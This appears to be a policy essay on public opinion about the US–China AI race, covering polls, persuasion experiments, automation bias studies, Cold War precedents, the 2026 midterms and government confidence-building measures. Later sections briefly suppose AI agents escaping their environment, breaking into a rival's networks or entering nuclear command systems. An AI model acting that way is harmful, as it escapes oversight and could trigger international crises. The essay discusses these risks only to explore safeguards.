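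Americans know least about how advanced rival countries are in AI. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said they were about equal and 33 percent were not sure. Tests of released models put American companies roughly four to eight months ahead, so only the 12 percent who named the United States gave the answer that best fits those tests. The question did not say what "developing" AI included, so some of the others may have been thinking of robots or factories rather than language models.

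Using AI does not correct this impression. Chatbot users were more likely than other people to say the United States was ahead (16 percent versus 9 percent) and less likely to be unsure, but 36 percent of each group thought China was ahead. People can learn something about what AI can do and where it fails by using a chatbot, but very little about foreign laboratories.

The belief that China is strong in AI predates DeepSeek. In a survey that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, 46 percent of respondents asked about American AI research rated it above average or best in the world, while 52 percent of those asked about Chinese research gave it those ratings, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. GovAI, then a research group at Oxford, warned that exaggerating China's capability could worsen tensions.

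### Wanting to win, and wanting rules

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but how large that majority looks depends on which answers pollsters count. Pew found that 43 percent considered American leadership extremely or very important and another 34 percent considered it somewhat important, for a total of 77 percent. A year earlier, a Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a group that promotes American competitiveness in technology, found that a similar share, 79 percent, thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

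People who know more about AI may care more about their country leading in it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) draws on a survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025. Those who rated themselves more familiar with AI attached more importance to American leadership, after the researchers allowed for age, sex and education. They were not significantly more or less worried about China leading in AI. RAND infers that familiarity makes people want the technology's benefits, while worry about China leading comes from broader views of China.

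RAND also concludes that the public shares the administration's view of AI as a contest the country must win. The survey does not fully support this conclusion, because respondents rated the importance of leading on a scale from 0 to 10 but were not asked what they would give up to lead.

Support for developing AI quickly falls sharply when pollsters mention a downside. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of respondents to the 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats chose the rules. The wording probably increased support for them. It combined safety with data security, so someone worried only about their medical records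 would have chosen the same answer as someone worried about superintelligence. It also referred to maintaining rules, which sounds less drastic than adding new ones, and did not mention China.

The private pollster Change Research did mention China when it asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 to choose between stricter rules and keeping America's lead. A majority chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority also supported slowing China's AI development. Many voters apparently want their own companies to be careful and China's to be held back, which makes sense to an American but would look threatening in Beijing.

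A forced choice can also hide people's preference for an option it leaves out. In an American poll of 1,040 people reported by TIME, respondents overwhelmingly preferred a third option, development with guardrails, when the pollsters offered it.

Small changes in wording can affect poll results on AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it, and 58 to 61 percent supported a pause. Support was 51 percent when Rethink Priorities, a research group, said only that "some" leaders had signed. The Jamestown Foundation, which describes both polls, notes the difference in wording, but the pollsters also used different samples, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

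As Americans have become more familiar with AI, more of them have come to see it as harmful. The share who say it does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, according to Gallup's surveys for Bentley University (2026). Nearly two-thirds say AI is advancing too quickly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), and 65 percent told the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate it. News about jobs and accidents could explain the change as well as first-hand knowledge could. Still, the surveys don't support the idea that people fear AI only because they haven't tried it.

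### How a rival changes opinion about weapons

Americans are more likely to support developing AI weapons if other countries have done so first. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had already developed them, but were told nothing new about the weapons themselves, 53 percent were in favour and 32 percent against (Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*).

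The survey question illustrates the security dilemma. Its second wording describes a world where the rival has already acted, and many Americans may think they live in that world, since they are three times as likely to believe that China leads in AI as that the United States does. A false belief about the rival could therefore increase support for weapons that people would otherwise oppose. But Gallup did not test this link, and a person can think China has better chatbots without thinking it has better weapons.

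People who fear AI do not necessarily oppose its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. Three, such as analysing satellite images to find supply routes, did not involve killing. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units with no human involved.

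The automatic defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. People who rated AI's benefits one point higher were 0.45 points more supportive of the six uses overall, while those who scored one point higher for hawkishness were 0.17 points more supportive.

Each extra point of perceived risk from AI went with 0.10 points more support for its military use, though the researchers had expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose such use. The association is small, but it counts against the hope that warnings about AI will make the public more peaceful. This may be because people who think AI is dangerous don't want to face a rival's AI without their own, or because people who think AI matters a great deal rate both its risks and its uses highly. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell these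 explanations apart with a single survey.

### Chinese and other publics

Chinese respondents rated the six military uses higher than Europeans did, and they distinguished less sharply between lethal and non-lethal ones. Polls in China need cautious interpretation because respondents may avoid answers that sound critical of the government or the army, and online panels tend to miss poorer and rural people. However, Taiwan, where people can criticise the government freely, showed a similar pattern. This suggests that fear of speaking out does not explain all of the Chinese support, though people in Taiwan have their own reason to want a strong defence. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support, and differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest.

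The Chinese public supports military AI, but it also supports regulating AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared how strongly people in seven countries agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was strongest in China, Britain and the United States, slightly weaker in Germany and Brazil, and weakest in India and South Africa, though many people there also wanted regulation. Across these countries, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation, as were those who saw AI as a high risk.

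The question doesn't define "regulation". A Chinese respondent might think of the state's existing controls on online content, while an American might think of safety tests, and people can agree that a new technology needs some regulation without wanting to slow it down. There are fewer polls on whether Chinese people want AI development to slow down. The Jamestown Foundation's survey of students at elite Chinese universities found less desire for a pause than the American polls had. These students may one day work in government or AI companies, but they don't represent the Chinese public.

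The seven-country survey and RAND's American results together suggest that people who know more about AI are more likely to want it regulated and also more likely to want their own country to lead. Educating the public might strengthen both demands, but this correlation does not show whether it would. People who follow AI closely also differ from others in their jobs, politics and interests, and some may have read about AI because they already cared which country would win.

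### Experiments with arms-race messages

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving different information to randomly chosen groups. Very few have done so with the AI race. Zhang and Dafoe ran the most relevant experiment as part of their 2019 study. They told all participants that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all humanity.

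Participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this worsened the race, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. Only the Musk article clearly changed opinions. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, according to GovAI's summary, but did not significantly increase support for cooperation. The appeals to patriotism and common humanity had little effect.

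Many participants did not treat investment and cooperation as alternatives. With all groups combined, answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Those who read the Musk article were more likely to see a conflict between investment and cooperation, and GovAI concludes that people need an explanation of the trade-off. But the Hawking article also warned of war and did not have this effect, so the success of one article out of three could be partly due to the speaker, the exact wording or luck.

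The experiment cannot show how the phrase "arms race" affects opinion, because even the people who read no article had first read that an arms race was beginning. If that statement made everyone more competitive, comparing the groups would not reveal it. A better test would omit the statement for some participants.

Experiments like this measure what people say minutes after reading one message. Outside a survey, someone who reads a warning about war may hear a senator warn about China the same day, and the effects of both may fade by the next election. Leaders' circumstances differ even more from those in the experiment, because leaders receive secret briefings, answer to generals and donors, and must live with the consequences of their decisions.

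Information about AI's abilities can also weaken support for rules. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which messages described AI's effects on the environment as either positive or negative. Participants who read the positive message were less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. People may react differently to messages about weapons or China.

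In 2019 GovAI called for experiments that would give people accurate facts about American and Chinese AI and measure how their opinions changed. Published examples are still hard to find, which is a serious gap because so many people are wrong or unsure about who is ahead. Researchers could tell a random half of their participants that the best released Chinese models trail American ones by several months, then ask everyone about safety rules, export controls and autonomous weapons. If support for autonomous weapons depends on the belief that a rival is ahead, the correction should reduce that support. But it could increase support among people who had given up on winning and now learn that their country has a lead to protect. Asking the same people again a few months later would show whether the effect lasted.

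### A little knowledge and too much trust

There is better evidence on whether knowing about AI helps people use its advice sensibly. In an experiment published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn studied automation bias among about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples represented all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

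Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which they saw each picture for only 7 or 10 seconds, with some features partly or completely hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The adviser either had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

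The researchers also scored each person's background in AI. The score combined familiarity (having heard or read about AI), experience (such as programming or using AI applications) and knowledge (measured with the two quiz questions). The table shows the researchers' estimates of how often people at different levels changed their answers after advice from AI.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
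|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined score | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with very little background in AI tended to stick to their own judgement. Those with somewhat more were the most willing to defer to the machine, and those with the most relied more on their own judgement again. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners know enough to feel confident but not enough to see their mistakes.

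The rise in reliance deserves more attention than the fall. On the curve fitted to the data, reliance peaks at a combined score of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average person scored 0.23. If knowledge caused the difference, teaching the average person a little about AI would make them rely on it more. But in the raw averages, the peak comes earlier, near the average score, so its position is uncertain. The fall to 16 percent is also uncertain, because that figure matches the curve's value at a perfect score of 1 and nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the curve gives about 19 percent, nearly the same as for beginners.

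Changing an answer was sometimes the right choice, since the AI's advice was often correct. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the advice, with accuracy rising from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. However, the researchers measured what people already knew about AI and did not teach them more. Although they adjusted for age, sex, education and country, other differences between informed and uninformed people could have produced the curve.

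In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong advice from AI in 3.9 percent of trials, and civilians in 9 percent. When the researchers counted only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for other differences, they estimated error rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians. Both groups rejected correct advice in 44 to 45 percent of trials.

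The cadets had much stronger AI backgrounds than the civilians, but the results do not show that this knowledge helped them resist wrong advice. When the researchers controlled for whether someone was a cadet, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. Military training, motivation or skill may have mattered more. Cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, although practice scores did not predict who did so either. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, when people had seen more of AI's mistakes.

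The cadets were more likely than the civilians to see many beneficial uses for AI, but also more likely to call it dangerous and less likely to think it more accurate than people. They paid attention to how thoroughly an adviser, human or machine, had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. For the civilians, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent, so learning that an adviser was still in testing made almost no difference to them.

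## How public opinion could restrain governments, or push them on

Polls record what people want, but governments often do something else. For public understanding of AI to restrain a race, people have to learn something accurate about AI or the rival, and what they learn has to make them want more caution. They have to care enough to vote, protest or donate because of it. Leaders then have to change policy in response, and the rival government has to notice and hold back too.

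If each of the five steps has a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, all five will happen about 17 percent of the time. If each chance is 50 percent, that falls to about 3 percent. Restraint can do some good even without the last step, because a more careful country has fewer accidents. But a government that sees its rival speeding up will find it hard to stay careful for long.

The Cold War provides the best tests of these steps. Nuclear weapons were also secret, technical and frightening, and historians have had decades to study what public pressure achieved.

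### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Radioactive dust, or fallout, reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died that autumn. In Japan more than 30 million people signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In St Louis, researchers collected children's baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. They reported in 1961 that levels in the teeth had risen during the early 1950s, a finding parents could understand without knowing how a bomb worked.

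The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviets resumed in 1961 and the Americans followed. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the movement against nuclear weapons, gives protest much of the credit for the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, also credited worldwide concern about fallout. Other historians put more weight on the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev ten months earlier, and on their shared wish to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Both sides could also detect tests in the atmosphere without sending inspectors to the other's territory, which helped. These explanations are compatible, since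 concern about fallout helps explain why governments kept negotiating for years, and the crisis why they succeeded in 1963.

Leaders also shaped opinion. When Kennedy announced the treaty, letters to Congress were heavily against it. He and a citizens' committee campaigned for it, polls found about 80 percent support by September, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. To win over the military chiefs, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests. People had demanded an end to fallout and largely got it, but the arms race continued with underground testing. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty.

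### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed a freeze under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Because the freeze applied to both sides, supporters could answer the charge that they wanted to let the Soviets win. In June 1982 as many as a million people attended a rally in New York. That November, voters in eight of the nine states that held a statewide vote on the freeze approved it, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a weakened resolution supporting it.

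President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze and continued his nuclear build-up. In 1984 he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. Polls had found that most Americans wanted a freeze, so millions of them must have voted for Reagan anyway. They cared more about other things, such as the economy.

The movement still had some influence. Congress limited a new long-range missile, the MX, to 50 instead of the 100 Reagan wanted. Reagan softened his language about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Wittner credits protest in America and Europe. Others credit the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who took office in 1985, or Reagan's horror of nuclear war, and some conservatives credit the build-up. Public pressure probably made it easier for Reagan to negotiate, but the treaty also required a Soviet leader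 who wanted one, and American voters had no say in who led the Soviet Union.

### When alarm raised the demand for weapons

The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Americans that the Soviet Union had a very powerful rocket, and many wrongly concluded that it was ahead in missiles generally. President Dwight Eisenhower had reassuring photographs from spy planes but would not reveal them. In early interviews, many Americans were fairly calm. Alarm grew as newspapers, generals and opposition politicians took up the subject. One of those politicians, Lyndon Johnson, began Senate hearings in November.

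Eisenhower resisted the largest demands for military spending, but he sped up missile programmes, created NASA and signed a law that put federal money into science education. The education money did not threaten the Soviet Union, so the same public alarm can lead to harmless measures or provocative ones, depending on what leaders offer.

In the 1960 election, Kennedy campaigned on a missile gap with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Politicians with better access to information than the public made the same error. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, heard the CIA's estimates in person but preferred higher figures from an executive at Convair, which built American missiles. When Kennedy, as a candidate, asked CIA director Allen Dulles how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department.

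Kennedy won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points. Almost any issue could have decided so close an election, and his religion, a recession and the television debates also mattered, so nobody can show that the missile gap made him president. Its effect on later policy is clearer. The journalist David Halberstam described a meeting where Kennedy's advisers argued that 450 new missiles would do the same job as the 950 the Pentagon wanted. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, agreed but still asked for 950 because he thought Congress would savage him for requesting fewer. By then officials knew the gap was false, but they had to deal with legislators and voters who had spent years hearing that it was real.

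### Whom people believe

Few people can check claims about foreign weapons or laboratories, so they rely on people they trust. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that citizens take many of their opinions from politicians and commentators on their own side. If leaders of both parties agree, most of the public follows, and if they disagree, voters split along party lines. Other research suggests that citizens rely less on these leaders. In experiments published in 2017, Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff found that people also adjust their views on foreign policy to those of other ordinary people.

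On security, governments have a further advantage because they choose which secrets to release. In 2004, Chaim Kaufmann used this to explain why so many Americans had accepted inflated claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. Journalists and most legislators could not examine the intelligence, and the president's claims carried extra authority because of his office. A government could inflate claims about a secret Chinese model in the same way.

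Leaders respond to public opinion, which can push them toward using force as well as hold them back. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo described an imaginary crisis to members of Israel's parliament and varied what they said about public opinion. The legislators were more willing to use force when they read that the public supported it.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

American politics in late 2026 tested several of these steps at once. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit and published a warning of world-ending consequences, which spread widely online. More than 1,000 AI researchers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which endorsed a coordinated slowdown. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one too. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google supported him (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump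 Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*).

Warnings from companies that profit from developing AI quickly are more persuasive than the same warnings from campaigners. But the warnings could partly serve the companies' interests, since a coordinated slowdown could protect the leading laboratories from newer competitors.

Trump rejected the argument the next day. He said the government could add guardrails, but that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also argued, in ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), that winning the race would itself help with the risks. Later that month he called the idea of AI taking over a "hoax" and suggested that its critics might be helping China, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. His AI adviser David Sacks and others claimed that Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit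 groups, which Coxon denied. Such attacks give the president's supporters a reason to dismiss a warning without considering the evidence.

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported a September poll in which about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast. If Republicans had simply copied their party's leader, far fewer would have thought so. But Trump and Musk, a major Republican donor, were giving them opposite advice, so the poll does not show that they had made up their minds independently.

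This concern had little to do with better knowledge of China, since most Americans were still wrong or unsure about which country was ahead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways, and that most wanted AI to slow down but also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. A president can claim support from those respondents for either regulating AI or racing China.

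Congress did not act quickly. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections, although a few senators were trying. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the lack of consensus partly to Trump's opposition.

### Did voters punish the AI industry?

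On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. One exit poll found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, and voters passed more than 40 local measures restricting data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The exit poll does not show that fear of advanced AI decided the election. It combined AI with data centers, so it also counted voters who were only angry about electricity bills. Voters can also have several major reasons for a choice. CBS News (2026) read its own exit polls as a verdict on Trump and the economy, and reported that most voters also opposed his tariffs and the war in Iran. The local measures are also weak evidence of a national revolt. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points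 out that 21 of them were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Cato generally opposes regulation, but its count is a useful correction.

The campaigns offer some evidence that AI mattered. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats in Texas and Ohio won after campaigning on unease about data centers. Musk spent roughly $224 million on Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly all the statewide races. A Republican lobbyist for technology companies said the "beat China" message had not resonated where the party needed it to.

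However, Democrats also won in places where data centers were not a central issue, and a lobbyist explaining a defeat is not a neutral source. Industry money had been more effective in the spring, when it helped defeat Alex Bores, a New York politician, in a House primary. Fewer people vote in primaries, and they pay less attention. Researchers would have to compare similar districts with and without a local fight over data centers to estimate AI's effect on the November result.

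Even a real revolt against data centers might not slow the race much, because some construction may move abroad. Cato notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

### What Trump changed

Five days after the election, CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails." He added that he did not want rules to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, reports that Trump answered "absolutely" when asked whether he would work with Democrats on AI safety.

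This was a smaller change than the headlines implied. Trump had already mentioned guardrails in September, and in November he still said the danger was not as real as people claimed. Lautier also points to Trump's order of December 2025, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Nobody had yet written the guardrails he now accepted. Later in November, at the APEC summit, he again rejected international regulation of AI.

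The timing suggests that the defeat affected his tone, but he did not blame AI for it. In CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), he attributes it to weak candidates, the war, petrol prices, dislike of Israel and bad messaging. His position had also started to change before the vote. On 29 September he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on safety audits that left room for later regulation. He may have been responding to polls by then, or to the executives' warnings and the summer's accidents with AI agents.

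Public opinion most likely had an indirect effect. Voters who were mainly unhappy about prices and the war gave Congress to a party that wants more AI regulation, and Trump now has to bargain with it. Public concern about AI made an agreement more attractive to him. Nobody has shown that this concern was the main cause, let alone that people had come to understand AI better.

### What the new Congress can do

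Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will need at least four Republicans. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republicans in the House, so Trump can still block most AI laws.

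The Democrats also disagree among themselves. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes proposals for federal safety standards, mandatory incident reports, continuous independent evaluation and a "kill switch", while Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. They have not agreed on whether federal rules should override state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

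In early December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, costing at least a million dollars, to halt all frontier AI development. Its model is the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, which asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons. Campaigns to halt AI would likewise do well to ask both the United States and China to stop. Most Americans want to stay ahead of China, so a halt that bound only American companies would probably lose support as soon as opponents pointed out that Chinese companies could continue.

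Members of both parties found it easier to agree on restricting China. Newly released licensing records strengthened a bipartisan push for stricter chip controls by showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers. One bill would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

The public learned accurate information about the chip approvals, but politicians responded with more confrontation toward China. Chinese leaders looking for signs of American restraint would notice the chip bills at least as much as any new safety rules for American companies. Both policies may be sensible, but together they make China less likely to see American caution as an offer to slow down and to respond with caution of its own.

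### Public pressure in China

Since 2023, China's government has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, although Trump says that China has no guardrails. These rules are largely about controlling information and are not evidence that China would slow down. But an American who knew about them would have less reason to accept that any regulation at home means falling behind.

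Chinese citizens cannot vote out their leaders or organise a national campaign against government policy, but they can still make their leaders nervous. From 2008 the US embassy in Beijing published hourly readings of fine-particle pollution, which often showed much dirtier air than official reports did. After years of smog and online anger, the Chinese government began publishing its own readings and in 2013 adopted a national plan to clean the air. In November 2022 people in several cities protested against lockdowns, and the government dropped most Covid restrictions the next month. The virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering, so the protests were probably only part of the reason.

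The smog case resembles American worry about fallout. In both cases, people had a reliable measurement of something that harmed their families, and the government could fix it without appearing weak abroad. AI could create similar pressure in China if it destroyed many jobs or caused a visible accident. People would find it much harder to call for slowing down in a contest with the United States, because the authorities could treat that as disloyal.

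Nationalist anger is easier to express, and the government sometimes uses it. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss studied how Chinese leaders decide whether to permit protests against foreign countries. They allowed large demonstrations after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, they kept students off the streets. Leaders who permit protests show the other side that a concession would hurt them politically at home, while preventing protests leaves room for a deal. Chinese leaders who encouraged anger over chip controls might later find it harder to accept a compromise on AI.

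The Chinese government also controls much of what its citizens learn about American AI and politics. It could report American calls for a slowdown as evidence that cooperation is possible, or as a trick to hold China back. If American public opinion influences Beijing, it will probably be through the officials and experts who advise Chinese leaders, much more than through a popular movement in China like the freeze movement.

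### Officials, legislators and journalists

In a crisis, public opinion is too slow to help. A president who has minutes to judge a warning will depend on advisers, so their understanding of AI matters far more than the public's. Voters have more influence over decisions that take months or years, such as budgets, laws and treaties, and over who holds office when a crisis comes.

Teaching a few hundred officials and legislators is also much easier than teaching 250 million adults. Officials and legislators can study secret evidence and ask about the limits of a test. But experts can still be biased. In 2022, Kertzer compared experiments on political leaders and ordinary citizens and found that the two groups usually reacted in similar ways. The Air Force's analysts were experts, but they overestimated Soviet missiles more than anyone else did. A fuller briefing can also alarm a leader who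 had underestimated the rival.

Independence therefore matters as much as knowledge. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress had set up in the 1970s as its own expert body, published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on Reagan's plan for a space-based defence against nuclear missiles. Carter concluded that a nearly perfect defence was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon objected, but legislators who doubted the plan now had an argument from someone who did not work for the Pentagon or its contractors. Congress closed the office in 1995.

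The House gained a partial substitute in November 2026, when members of both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to quickly investigate the causes of AI accidents and advise Congress on how to respond. That could help if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network and legislators were tempted to assume the worst about either government. But the caucus had just over two dozen members at its launch and will rely on contacts in companies and intelligence agencies for much of its information.

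Journalists can correct errors for both officials and the public, but they can also spread them, as many newspapers did with the supposed missile gap. If incident reports were compulsory and evaluations were published, reporters today could check claims by officials and companies against them.

If governments can improve only one group's understanding, officials and legislators are a better choice than the public, because they can act within days on what they learn. But they would still need a public prepared to accept a modest response. McNamara, for example, asked for 950 missiles even though he understood that 450 were enough.

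## Agreements and warning channels between governments

Voters can press only their own government to hold back. To influence a rival, a government has to deal with it directly. Rivals who distrust each other usually start with confidence-building measures, such as notifications and hotlines, which make a state's actions easier to interpret without limiting its forces. These measures may stop a government that is about to respond to an attack it wrongly believes has happened, although they will not stop one that has decided on war.

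### How the measures work

Advance notice keeps one government's actions from surprising another. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce every launch of a long-range ballistic missile at least 24 hours beforehand, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. A radar crew that sees a missile where and when the other side announced one has good reason to think it is a test.

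Advance notice of a launch has to reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the Russian radar operators. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike. With AI, a government might notify others before a large test of agents that carry out cyberattacks, or as soon as it learned that an agent had escaped.

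A hotline lets a government ask about an unannounced event, and rules of conduct make such events rarer. Under a 1972 agreement, American and Soviet warships stopped simulating attacks on each other and used agreed signals, and naval officers from both sides met privately every year to review the worst encounters. A similar rule for AI might keep each government's automated agents out of the other's nuclear warning and command networks.

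Governments can also share testing methods. Test scores depend on the software around a model, so two governments that test differently can reach different conclusions about the same system. A common method would make it harder to mistake a high score that comes from the test setup for a breakthrough. It would also show more clearly when a rival is close behind, which can tempt both sides to cut corners on safety. Governments can reduce this risk by sharing methods without results, such as how to check whether a model can break out of its test environment.

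Pledges to keep humans in control of strikes are the hardest to check. A satellite cannot show whether an officer or a program approved a strike, and a government could remove the need for an officer's approval with a software update. Such pledges work mainly inside the state that makes them, where officers and lawyers can cite them against proposals to save time by automating the decision.

### Why governments hold back

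Rivals rarely agree to limit their forces, even though arming is expensive and they should often prefer smaller ones. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to prove a state is complying may also reveal how to defeat it. If no level of access can prove compliance without revealing too much, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would keep it.

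Suppose a state that breaks an agreement gains 10 if it gets away with it and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. Cheating does not pay if the chance of being caught, d, satisfies

30d > 10(1 − d),

which means that d must be above 25 percent. Now suppose the agreement would save each state 5, but giving inspectors enough access for a 25 percent chance would expose weaknesses worth 8 to the rival. Both states will refuse. If a new inspection method gave the same chance while exposing weaknesses worth only 3, both would accept. Trust has not changed in this example, only the inspection method.

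The fear has some basis. UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, and press reports later said that the United States had used information from the inspections to help choose targets for its bombing in December 1998.

Inspections can expose military secrets, and AI makes this problem worse. An inspector can count the missile tubes on a submarine without learning how its sonar works. To check that a targeting system always waits for human approval, an inspector would have to examine the software, and might then learn how it picks targets and how to fool it. An inspector with access to a model could also copy it. Counting chips in a data center reveals less, but it does not show what the chips are used for.

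Confidence-building measures require much less disclosure than weapons limits, which helps explain why the United States and China have discussed a warning channel but not a cap on military AI. But disclosure becomes a problem again whenever one side has to prove that an incident was an accident.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them the previous November. The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and China objected to American technology restrictions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which treated the talks mainly as a way to manage security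 risks. It adds that the Chinese side seemed to see them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done.

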